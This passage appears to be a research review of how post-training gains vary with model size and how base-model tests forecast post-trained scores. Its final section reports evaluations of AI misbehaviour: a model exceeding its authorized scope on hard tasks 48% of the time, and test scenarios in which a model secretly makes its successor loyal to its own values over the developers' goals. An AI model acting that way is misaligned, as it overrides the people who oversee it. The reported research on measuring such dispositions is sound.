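| 1 billion | 320 billion | 52.5 | 14.1 | 20.1 | 6.0 |

The 1-billion model with 320 billion tokens and the 4-billion model with 80 billion used about the same pretraining compute. After all the post-training, the smaller model leads by 20.1% to 15.7%. When both sizes have 160 billion tokens, the larger one leads by 27.8% to 17.5%. (If one counts continued pretraining, the larger model in the first comparison had about 40% more compute and still lost.)

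The smaller model was already ahead as a base model, so the first comparison does not show that post-training reversed the benefit of size. It was ahead even when both models had trained on 80 billion tokens, which is odd, because a larger model trained on the same text normally predicts it better. The training settings may explain this. The 4-billion-parameter model had a lower learning rate and batches twice as large, so it made half as many updates on the same text. Qi and colleagues suggest instead that larger models do better only once pretraining nears saturation, which they place at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. That does not fit well, since the 4-billion-parameter model overtook the smaller one at only 40 tokens per parameter.

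EvoLM cannot give a value of D for post-training as a whole, because the researchers tested base models by likelihood and tuned models by generated answers, using different questions. From 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, at 160 billion tokens, the base score rises by 3.0 points and the final mathematics score by 10.3. Subtracting one gain from the other would mix the effect of post-training with the effects of the scoring rule and the subject. The subject clearly matters, since the same two tuned models scored 28.2% and 29.6% on tests of code, logic, tables and commonsense, a gap of only 1.4 points.

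The step from SFT to reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison, because the questions and the scoring rule stay the same. D for that step is −1.5 points at 80 billion tokens and +1.1 at 160 billion, and values this small could easily be noise.

### Does reinforcement learning help larger models more?

In a second controlled experiment, reported in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, then applied reinforcement learning without SFT. As in the first experiment, the larger model gained no more than the smaller one, though it scored higher on MATH both before and after reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain much more than quadrupling the number of parameters did.

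Here the base models wrote out their answers, so the same scoring rule applied to both kinds of model, but the prompts differed. Base models got eight solved examples, while post-trained models got none because their training had already rewarded them for using the right format. If the examples helped the large base model more than the small one, the small model's gain would be overstated and D would be too low. The 4-billion-parameter model also had only 12.5 tokens per parameter, against 50 for the smaller model.

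Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, seem to disagree. They applied one reinforcement learning method to released Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and fitted

log(error) = −k(N) × log(X) + E(N)

where the error is the share of problems the model gets wrong, N is the model's size and X is the amount of training data or compute. E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is the learning efficiency, which rose with size and began to level off above 32 billion parameters. The same formula fitted four Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

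Part of the disagreement may come from how gains are measured. Suppose that a small model improves from 40% to 50% and a large one from 70% to 80%. Both gain 10 points, so D is zero. But the small model has lost a sixth of its errors and the large one a third, so the large model gains more on a measure based on the logarithm of the error. For the EvoLM models with 160 billion tokens, the sign of the difference depends on the measure. Reinforcement learning removed 5.4% of the smaller model's errors and 7.4% of the larger one's, yet the smaller model gained slightly more in log-odds (0.37 against 0.31).

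The studies differ in other ways too. Tan and colleagues covered a much wider range of model sizes but had no control over the pretraining. They also ordered the training problems by how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved them, which may suit some sizes better than others.

### Chess models from 5 million to 1 billion parameters

Chess makes it practical to compare more than two model sizes. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of ten sizes to predict the next move in human games, then fine-tuned them on puzzles. Before answering, a fine-tuned model writes out several possible continuations of the game, using only chess moves. During reinforcement learning, a model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on four main sizes,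 from 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting from 36 combinations of size and pretraining length.

This setting avoids one of the worst confounds because base and tuned models can take the same test without a chat template or solved examples. Each puzzle consists of the moves of a game so far, which is what a base model has learned to continue. The remaining difference is that the base models answer without first writing out any continuations.

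Shen and colleagues summarized the 36 runs in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, L is the pretraining loss and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The function f gives the score when C is 10²⁰ operations, and it rises as the loss falls. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C:

g(N, T) = a + b × log₁₀ T + c × log₁₀ N

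where T is the number of pretraining tokens and N the number of parameters. Pretraining loss ranked the models' scores after reinforcement learning almost perfectly (a correlation of −0.99 at the highest compute).

The constant c is the closest thing here to a measure of how model size interacts with post-training. The researchers refitted the formula four times, leaving out a different model size each time. Across these fits, a tenfold increase in size added 0.4 to 1.4 points to g, while a tenfold increase in pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9. Larger models therefore seem to gain slightly more from the same reinforcement learning compute, but the estimated effect of size varies more than threefold depending on which size is left out. The amount of pretraining text matters more, which agrees with the result of Bansal and colleagues.

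The refits also tested how well the formula predicts an unseen size. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest. People usually care about forecasting models larger than any in the data, which is the harder task.

Shen and colleagues fitted the formula on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the large models already scored near the maximum and appeared to gain little. With 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models, so the formula applies only to first attempts.

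Chess is a limited substitute for language. The models use only 81 different tokens, every answer is exactly right or wrong, and success requires no knowledge of the world. Chess models also learn faster from data. In the usual formula for pretraining loss, doubling the data removes about 38% of the loss that more data can reduce, compared with about 18% for language. Shen and colleagues say that their numbers are not predictions for language models. The relation may still have the same shape in language models. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and saved 14 checkpoints, longer pretraining again led to higher scores and faster gains. But that check used a single model size, so it provides no evidence about c.

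### Fitting a curve to released models

Someone who cannot afford pretraining can at least control the post-training. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* does this with six Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each got 5,000 examples from one of four business tasks, seen once. The loss on new examples followed a curve that falls with size toward a floor:

loss = L∞ + A × N^(−α)

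L∞ is the curve's floor, A sets its height, and α sets how quickly it falls. When the researchers updated all of a model's parameters, α was between 0.40 and 0.51. It was between 0.31 and 0.40 with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters. These estimates have wide margins of error because they are based on six points.

The study also varied the amount of fine-tuning data for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Tripling the examples cut the loss by about 20% on one task and 8% on another, and these percentages were nearly the same at all three sizes. In absolute terms, the larger models' loss fell less because it was lower to begin with.

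Three mixture-of-experts models fitted the curve best when placed on the size axis at the geometric mean of their total and active parameters. By this measure, a model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, counts as about 72 billion.

These curves show the effect of training a model on one narrow task, which is quite different from turning a base model into an assistant. The three mixture-of-experts models were already instruction-tuned. The other starting models probably were too, since one 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 on an instruction-following test before the study fine-tuned it. Lower loss was also associated with higher-rated work only within a model family. At similar sizes, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models on some tasks but performed them worse.

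### What "the same recipe" means

A training setting that suits one model size may not suit another. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that larger models pretrain best with a lower learning rate, fewer passes through the data and stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero. Researchers can either use identical settings at every size or tune each size separately.

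Suppose that a researcher tries two learning rates for post-training, with these gains in points:

| Learning rate | Gain, small model | Gain, large model | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low for both | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| High for both | 10 | 3 | −7 |
| Best for each | 10 | 9 | −1 |

All three values of D are correct, but the bottom row measures something different from the top two. The top two rows show what a particular procedure does at each size, which a developer needs to know before applying it unchanged to a bigger model. The bottom row shows how much post-training can add at each size after a search, which is closer to what users of commercial assistants get.

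The choice of learning rate can change the fitted exponent α even when it barely changes the average loss. In the study of released models, using one default rate when training all parameters raised the loss by an average of only 0.0048 nats (the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). But on one task, choosing the best rate for each size lowered α from 0.51 to 0.33, which means that a tenfold increase in size removes 53% of the loss above the floor instead of 69%. With LoRA, a single rate was close to the best at every size. At three times that rate, however, none of the 16 runs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved on its starting loss.

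Training every size alike often hurts the small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, pretrained models with randomly chosen settings and found that 7.9% of those with 4 million parameters came close to the best result for their size, compared with 28.1% of those with 134 million. With four settings per size, no scaling law was visible, and it took 256 settings per size to get an accurate one. They also recount the disagreement over whether developers should increase parameters much faster than data (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) or at the same rate (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022). Later work traced this disagreement partly to settings that had not been adjusted for scale.

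These percentages mean that the same number of trials is a less thorough search for the smaller model. Eight random trials have a 93% chance of including a near-best setting for the larger model but only a 48% chance for the smaller one, which would need about 32 trials to reach 93%. It is unknown whether post-training is as sensitive to the choice of settings.

The chess study used the same settings at every size, and two of its choices probably held back the small models. Fine-tuning on written-out continuations gave the larger models more varied correct answers. The small models did well without it, but the researchers used it at every size for consistency. They also found that they had not applied an intended adjustment for longer texts, and correcting this improved fine-tuning most for the smaller models. If reinforcement learning later made up for some of this harm, the study would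 overstate how much it helps small models.

Giving every size "the same amount" of training also requires choosing a unit. A step of reinforcement learning takes about 33 times as much compute on the 680-million-parameter chess model as on the 20-million one, so researchers can match the two on steps or on compute, but not both. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points, matching steps gives the large model an advantage of about 7.6 points. EvoLM fine-tuned both sizes on the same number of examples, but it again used batches twice as large for the larger model, which therefore received half as many updates.

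Studies also need a rule for handling failed runs. When Bansal and colleagues started reinforcement learning early in pretraining, some runs never improved, depending on the random seed, and the researchers reported the runs that improved. Leaving out failures makes the average gain look larger. It would also distort D if one size failed more often than another.

### Small models and light post-training

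The largest models in these experiments with controlled pretraining have 4 billion parameters. EvoLM and the study by Bansal and colleagues compare only two sizes after post-training. The chess study compares more sizes, but its models are even smaller.

The post-training is also far lighter than a commercial developer's. EvoLM's 100,000 SFT examples contain at most about 205 million tokens, because the researchers truncated each to 2,048 tokens. SFT for two of the K2-Horizon models used more than a thousand times as many. Developers also combine many subjects and several rounds of training, so an effect that is absent after one round on mathematics could still appear in their models.

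Nearly all the tasks in these experiments have a checkable answer. None of the experiments used human preferences as the reward or measured a disposition such as sycophancy, so they do not show whether post-training changes how dispositions vary with size. Other researchers have given identical post-training to models first trained on different text about AI, but that design tests the effect of data rather than size.

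## Predicting post-trained ability from base-model tests

A developer with several base models can usually afford to fully post-train only one or two, and would like to know in advance which to choose. A base-model test that predicts the post-trained model's score is enough for this purpose, even if the developer doesn't know what causes that score.

There are at least four things to forecast:

- the rank of several models after post-training
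- the level of a model's score
- the slope of the assistants' scores with size
- the individual problems on which a model will improve

A base-model test can predict how post-trained models rank without predicting their scores, how quickly those scores rise with model size, or which problems the models learned to solve. Suppose base models of three sizes score 20%, 40% and 60%, and their post-trained versions score 60%, 65% and 70%. The base scores rank the post-trained models correctly. But adding the average gain of 25 points to each base score gives a prediction 15 points too low for the smallest model and 15 points too high for the largest, and the base scores rise four times as fast with size. The scores also don't show which problems the post-trained models learned to solve.

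### Ranking models from different developers

Most published tests check whether base-model scores predict how post-trained models rank. Coding agents are a hard case, because base models usually cannot operate the tools. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix real faults in software projects, and its fixes are graded by running each project's tests. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) gave this task to six base models in *Before They Can Solve*. Five solved nothing, although their post-trained versions score between 38.8% and 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 20.2%, but its post-trained version ranks fourth of the six.

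Yu and colleagues therefore start the base model near the end of the job. They take a successful run by a strong assistant, find the first edit after which the project's tests pass, and give the base model everything before that edit. They then measure its ability in three ways.

*Likelihood of the successful edit.* This is the number of bits the model needs to encode the edit, divided by the edit's length in bytes:

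bits per byte = −(1/bytes) × Σ log₂ p(token | everything before it)

Lower is better, and dividing by bytes makes models with different tokens comparable.

*Choice between edits.* The model is shown the successful edit and three that failed the same tests. It may reason briefly before answering with a letter. The researchers rotate the options through all four positions and average the probabilities, so any bias toward answering "A" cancels out.

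*Continuation.* The model takes over the job for up to three steps. It succeeds if any of K attempts passes the tests.

The researchers built these probes from a separate benchmark, DeepSWE, and applied them to ten base models. They compared the results with the corresponding assistants' scores on SWE-bench Verified. A rank correlation of 1 means the models fall in the same order on both measures, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

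| Test of the base model | Rank correlation with assistants' scores |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of the successful edit | 0.96 |
| Continuation, 32 attempts | 0.95 |
| APTBench, research questions | 0.90 |
| APTBench, software questions | 0.88 |
| Choice between edits | 0.87 |
| RepoBench, completing code in a project | 0.83 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's output | 0.76 |
| MBPP, writing short programs | 0.09 |
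| HumanEval, writing short programs | −0.39 |

With ten models and no confidence intervals, the differences near the top of the table mean little. The APTBench rows also suggest that a test can predict well without measuring quite what its designers intended. APTBench is an earlier set of questions made from agents' work. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of its multiple-choice software questions and judged that 43% lacked a single correct answer. Its software score still ranks the models about as well as their own test, a carefully verified choice between edits.

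Another difficulty is that each developer post-trained its own model. A skilled laboratory may produce both a good base model and good post-training, so the two scores would correlate even if the base model mattered little. To check this, Yu and colleagues gave three base models identical supervised fine-tuning on 16.8 billion tokens. Nemotron 3 Nano then scored 28.5% on SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron 3 Super 53.1% and Qwen3.5-35B 61.2%. Their public assistants rank in the same order, as did all three probes when built from a third benchmark, SWE-Pro. However, a random ordering of three models would be correct one time in six, and two of the three probes reversed one pair when built from DeepSWE.

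*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check with four models. Its method, ASAP, lets a base model attempt a whole task by continuing a text log of commands and results. The log opens with three steps from another model's run, and the base model gets a short hint if it repeats itself or tries to submit without editing anything. All four models then received the same fine-tuning on 70,000 examples.

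| Model | Base, with ASAP | After identical fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 7.12% | 18.70% | 11.58 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 7.38% | 19.60% | 12.22 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 21.85% | 24.60% | 2.75 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 34.23% | 37.47% | 3.24 |

The four models rank in the same order after post-training, although the bottom two base scores are too close for their order to mean much. Size would have predicted the ranking poorly, because the 9-billion-parameter model beats two much larger ones. Ranking the four by total parameters gives a correlation of only 0.4. Qin and colleagues call the result a consistency check and do not claim that ASAP fully predicts post-trained performance, because they had few models and post-training can have a large effect.

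Outside coding, *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether base models can choose an answer that meets every criterion on a list over one of similar length that fails at least one. Among base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, accuracy on this test had a correlation of 0.91 with their post-trained versions' scores on AdvancedIF, a test of following complex instructions. Base models' scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU were only weakly related to their post-trained versions' scores on medical conversations. The test also correctly predicted that Qwen3-4B would beat the larger Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning, although this is only one pair and Qwen3-4B belongs to a newer generation.

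Showing the options together seems to matter. When Yu and colleagues scored each DeepSWE edit separately by its likelihood, the base models averaged 26.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and the rank correlation fell to 0.67. The models averaged 41.1% when they saw all four edits together. Bondielli and colleagues likewise found that likelihood scores rose steeply with size only when the options were in the prompt. But a base model learns to choose by letter partly from instruction data, so such a test may partly measure how much post-training the "base" model has already had. That could improve the test's forecasts but make them less informative about pretraining.

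### Why wide differences make ranking easy

Suppose that an assistant's score equals its base score plus a constant and a random error. If base scores vary across models with a standard deviation s, and the errors with a standard deviation e, the correlation between base and assistant scores is

s / √(s² + e²)

If e is 5 points, the correlation is 0.95 for a varied group of models with s = 15 and 0.37 for a group of closely matched models with s = 2. The forecasts are equally accurate in both groups, typically within about 5 points, but in the second group the errors are larger than the differences between models. This effect is called range restriction, and it weakens rank correlations in the same way.

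The ten assistants in the study by Yu and colleagues score from 38.8% to 80.6%. Six of them score above 69%, within about 11 points of each other. The rank correlation, when recalculated from the published scores for those six alone, falls from 0.87 to 0.60 for the choice between edits and from 0.95 to 0.78 for continuation. A developer choosing between serious candidates is more likely to be comparing models with scores this close than models spread across the full range.

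The base test can also have too narrow a range. On MBPP, the ten base models all scored between 67% and 86%, which leaves little room to separate assistants that differ by more than 40 points. Allowing more attempts can also narrow the range. When Yu and colleagues built the continuation probe from SWE-bench Verified, its rank correlation was 0.99 with 16 attempts but 0.91 with 32, because the strongest models were approaching the maximum score.

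### Ranking similar models

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested how well base-model measurements predict which of two same-size models will be better after fine-tuning. They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by changing the training objective, data mixture and filtering, then fine-tuned every variant on the same tasks. Across the 1,225 possible pairs, they checked how often a base measurement picked the better model, where guessing would be right half the time.

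| Base measurement | Commonsense | Questions with documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity at filling in gaps | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score on questions with documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Choosing the variant with the lower ordinary perplexity would have been right only about one time in three, which is worse than chance. This is probably because some variants had trained on filling in gaps. That training gave them less practice at predicting the next token, which raised their perplexity, but earlier work found that it helps with fine-tuning.

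Perplexity usually predicts post-trained ability well when models differ in size, as pretraining loss did in the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues. But a measure that closely tracks the effect of scale can still mislead someone choosing between two models of the same size.

Here too, accuracy depended on how far apart the models were after fine-tuning. When Zeng and colleagues sorted the pairs by this gap, the few-shot score was right about half the time for the fifth with the smallest gaps and about 90% of the time for the fifth with the largest. A classifier that combined all their base measurements did better overall, at 73% to 75%, but was also near chance on the closest pairs.

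Checkpoints from a single training run are even closer. *No Second Run* reports scores for 23 checkpoints of its 30-billion-parameter model before and after a small amount of supervised fine-tuning. The rank correlation between base and fine-tuned scores was 0.80 for 13 earlier checkpoints, whose base scores spanned 2.7 points, and 0.44 for 10 later ones, whose base scores spanned 1.2 points. In the earlier group, the checkpoint with the highest base score ranked third after fine-tuning, and the one that had ranked sixth came first.

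Ranking the checkpoints by how long they had trained is much simpler and does better. This ranking has a correlation of 0.96 with the fine-tuned scores in both groups, calculated from the published figures. A developer who always took the latest checkpoint would have chosen the best one each time. Small differences deserve little weight because the team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once and used different benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. Still, the fine-tuned scores kept improving while the base scores had nearly stopped rising, so a developer who watched only the base scores might have stopped training too early.

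ASAP may be more sensitive to late progress than conventional benchmarks are. In one pretraining stage of a model that Qin and colleagues trained, the ASAP score rose by 4.35 points between the midpoint and the end, while the average of conventional benchmarks rose by 0.09. They did not report fine-tuned scores for those checkpoints, so it is unknown whether the extra sensitivity improves forecasts of post-trained ability.

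### Levels and slopes

Base-model tests can rank post-trained models correctly but still poorly predict their scores. With ASAP, the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5 scored 34.2% and 37.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The developers' own post-trained versions scored 49.4% and 74.0% in the same researchers' tests. The order stayed the same, but the gap between the two models grew from 3.5 points to 24.6.

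A model's SWE-bench score also depends on the software that connects the model to its tools. Yu and colleagues list the same Qwen assistant at 69.2%, almost 20 points higher than Qin and colleagues measured. A forecast of the score therefore has to specify the whole setup.

None of these studies tested whether a base test predicts the slope with size, but the scores that Yu and colleagues published allow a rough trial. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, the assistants score 38.8% (Nano), 60.5% (Super) and 70.7% (Ultra). If Ultra's assistant did not exist yet, one could forecast its score by plotting the other two assistants' scores against their base-test scores, drawing a straight line through the two points, and reading off the value at Ultra's base-test score.

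| Base test | Nano | Super | Ultra | Forecast for Ultra's assistant | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between edits, DeepSWE | 28.7% | 41.2% | 46.1% | 69.1% | −1.6 |
| Continuation, DeepSWE | 2.5% | 14.2% | 26.7% | 83.7% | +13.0 |
| Continuation, SWE-bench Verified | 35.7% | 58.2% | 83.7% | 85.2% | +14.5 |

All three tests rank the family correctly, but two of them mispredict the largest assistant's score by 13 points or more. Assuming that the gain from Nano to Super would repeat gives 82.2%, which is closer than either continuation test. The choice between edits predicted the score very well, but that may be luck, since a line always fits two models perfectly and the developer may have post-trained the three sizes differently.

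The base slope can also change with the test setup. The Qwen3.5 base models gained 12.4 points on SWE-bench Verified from 9 to 35 billion parameters when Qin and colleagues ran them in a program called SWE-agent, but only 6.3 points in another called OpenHands. After identical fine-tuning, the gain in SWE-agent was 12.9 points. Someone who had tested the base models only in OpenHands would have expected about half that gain.

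### Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning

A developer may also want to know how much post-training will improve a model. Bansal and colleagues found that, on GSM8K and MATH, their base checkpoints with higher pass@k generally also had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning. They suggest that base pass@k might be a low-compute indicator of whether reinforcement learning will help.

The plot supports a narrower claim because it compares base scores with final scores, not with gains. A final score is the base score plus the gain, so the two scores will usually correlate whatever happens in training. The range restriction formula gives the size of this correlation, with gains in place of errors. If base scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and gains vary independently with a standard deviation of 5, the correlation between base and final scores is 0.95, even though base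 scores don't predict gains.

As noted earlier, their 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 1-billion-parameter one but did not gain more. A low starting score did not rule out a large gain either. After the smaller model had pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the share of GSM8K problems it solved at the first attempt from about 2% to about 18%. The checkpoints also differ in training length, which could again be a strong rival predictor, but the comparison does not include any rival predictor.

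### Which problems will improve

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examines individual problems instead of overall scores. It covers 18 post-training runs, most of them public, on two 1.5-billion-parameter base models. One is Qwen2.5-Math, and the other is a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already distilled from a stronger reasoning model, so it is a base model only in the sense that the later training started from it. Duan estimated each model's success rate on each competition problem from 64 to 256 attempts, and focused on problems that the starting model solved at least once but no more than about 10% of the time.

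A forecast of single problems can fail because the predictor is weak or because the outcome is mostly chance. To separate these, Duan divided the runs on each base model into two halves, averaged the gains on each problem within each half, and calculated the correlation r between the halves. The reliability of the average over all runs is then

R = 2r / (1 + r)

and no predictor can be expected to correlate with that average at more than √R, the noise ceiling. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.67, R is 0.80 and the ceiling is about 0.90. A predictor with a correlation of ρ captures ρ²/R of the variation that could be predicted.

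The ceiling was about 0.9 for both base models, so independent runs largely agreed on which problems improved. The base model's success rate correlated with the gain at only 0.19 for the distilled model and 0.29 for Qwen2.5-Math. The best signals available before training captured 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gains, respectively, and 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final success rates, which again shows that final success rates are easier to forecast than gains. On problems that the distilled model already solved more than half the time, its initial success rate correlated at +0.90 with the final success rate and −0.79 with the gain, because the best-solved problems had the least room to improve.

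An earlier post-trained checkpoint predicted the gains of a new run better than any signal from the base model. Part of this advantage was artificial, however. Both gains subtract the same estimate of the base model's success rate, so if that estimate is too low by chance, both gains look too large. Duan therefore repeated the comparison with separate base samples for the two runs:

| Predictor of a new run's gains | Distilled model, shared samples | Distilled model, separate samples | Qwen2.5-Math, shared samples | Qwen2.5-Math, separate samples |
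|---|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier checkpoint | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Success rate of a larger model | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The checkpoint still comes first, but by a smaller margin. This method works only if someone has already post-trained the same base model, however. Gains on the two base models correlated at just 0.25, although both are Qwen models with the same number of parameters. There is little reason to expect that the problems a small model improves on would show which ones a larger model will improve on.

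Whole tasks may be easier to forecast than single problems. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) applied instruction tuning to versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They compared each tuned model's scores across a range of tasks with those of its base model, prompted with worked examples. Each tuned model tended to do well on the same tasks as its base model, and the correlation was statistically significant. They conclude that instruction tuning extends what the base model can already do and does not create fundamentally new abilities.

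Some of that agreement would arise between any two models, because some tasks are easy for nearly every model, and guessing earns 50% on a yes/no task but only 25% on one with four options. A stricter test would check whether a tuned model resembles its own base model more than it resembles an unrelated one. The conclusion about new abilities is also based on supervised instruction tuning of fairly small models, so it may not apply to long reinforcement learning.

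### Simple rivals and larger sizes

A forecast is only impressive if it beats something easier. The studies set very different standards:

| Study | Simple rival | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Existing code benchmarks | The probes beat ordinary ones, but not clearly APTBench |
| Qin and colleagues | None reported for the fine-tuning check | Ranking by size gives 0.4, against 1.0 for ASAP |
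| Li and colleagues | Knowledge tests such as MMLU | The rivals were weak predictors |
| Zeng and colleagues | A coin toss, and perplexity | The best few-shot test beat both |
| *No Second Run* | None reported | Training length beats the base score |
| Bansal and colleagues | None reported | Unknown |
| Duan | A larger model's success rate | An earlier checkpoint won, narrowly in one case |
| Bigoulaeva and colleagues | The base model without examples | It stayed close to chance |

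No study in the table fitted a forecast on small models and then tested it on a held-out larger size. The chess study by Shen and colleagues did, and its forecast was least accurate for the largest size. In a similar test for language models, researchers would publish the forecast before anyone post-trained the larger model. The natural baseline would be a curve fitted to the smaller post-trained models' own scores, which requires no base-model test.

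## Predicting traits and behavior in deployed systems

The forecasts so far concern abilities such as coding and mathematics, where every developer wants higher scores. Dispositions such as sycophancy are harder to predict, because developers often use post-training to change them and don't all want the same changes. A forecaster has to guess both what the developer will want and how well the training will work.

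### Traits that developers choose

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam to admit ignorance. On factual questions it had to handle from memory, reinforcement learning gave Beam a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. The expected reward for answering equals the probability of being right, so this training favors answering only when that probability is above 50%. If another developer gave 0.2 for declining, the same model would learn to answer whenever the probability was above 20%. Testing the base model cannot show which reward a developer will choose.

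A simple formula shows what this does to a scaling curve. Suppose that a base model shows some trait at a rate B, the developer wants a rate t, and post-training moves the model a fraction w of the way there. The assistant's rate is then

A = B + w(t − B)

Let the trait be unprompted encouragement, which appears in 40% of the small base model's replies and 60% of the large one's.

| Developer's target t | w, small and large | Assistant, small to large | Assistant slope |
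|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 and 0.8 | 16% to 20% | +4 |
| 50% | 0.8 and 0.8 | 48% to 52% | +4 |
| 10% | 0.6 and 0.9 | 22% to 15% | −7 |

The base slope is 20 points in every row. Whatever the target, if post-training works equally well at both sizes, the trend shrinks but keeps its direction. If post-training works better on the large model, the trend can reverse.

A disposition can also change quickly between releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. This comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training, because OpenAI also credits advances in pretraining for the new model.

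### Base differences that survive post-training

Some dispositions of base models persist after post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training differed only in its text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

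The test describes 4,174 situations and offers two actions for each, one of them misaligned. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values instead of the developers' goals. All four base models were trained on multiple-choice questions late in training, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain the differences.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, questions based on articles | Misaligned choices, questions based on textbooks |
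|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers wrote the synthetic documents around the article questions, so the textbook questions test whether the effects generalize. The benefit of good examples generalized, but the harm from bad ones did not.

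All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference training, on 270,000 pairs of responses. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions and the model with good examples on 9%. The gap between them was 36 points before post-training and 25 after, so about 70% of it remained. In the formula above, w would be about 0.3.

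But w was evidently not the same for all four models. The model trained on bad examples was the most misaligned before post-training, but afterward it was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. They trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

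All four models are the same size, so the study provides no evidence about a trend with size. If w is 0.3 at every size, assistants will keep most of a base trend, but if w rises with size, the trend could vanish or reverse. Tice and colleagues cite earlier evidence that pretraining has more influence in larger models, and leave the question to future work. Their post-training was also light, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by AI. A developer who targeted deception and power-seeking might remove more of the difference.

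The study also gives a reason not to measure base dispositions too early. The researchers trained a finished base model on a further billion tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout pretraining. The late documents had nearly the same effect as ten times as much text spread over the whole run. A base curve drawn from checkpoints before that last stage would not show this effect.

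### Human-likeness across generations

When post-training changes from one generation to the next, base models and assistants can drift apart. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from 208,021 participants with about 26 million responses. For each response, the researchers calculated

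−ln P(what the participant actually did)

and took the average, so a lower score means that the model's predictions are closer to human behavior. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every direct comparison.

In Alibaba's Qwen family, base models improved with each generation while the gap between them and their instruction-tuned versions widened. The table gives the gap as Cohen's d, the difference in scores divided by their standard deviation.

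| Generation | Gap between base and tuned models |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Someone who had seen only the base results would have overestimated how much the tuned models improved. The gap between the two groups could have widened because the tuned models improved more slowly, even if they did not become less human-like. The four generations differ in their data and training methods, so the widening gap is a trend over time and not an effect of size.

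The measure does favor base models in one respect, because it penalizes confidence. Suppose that 70% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 70% scores 0.61 on average. A model that gives it 99% scores 1.39, more than twice as bad, although A is the most likely option under both models. Post-training often makes models more confident, so it could worsen the score without changing which response has the highest probability.

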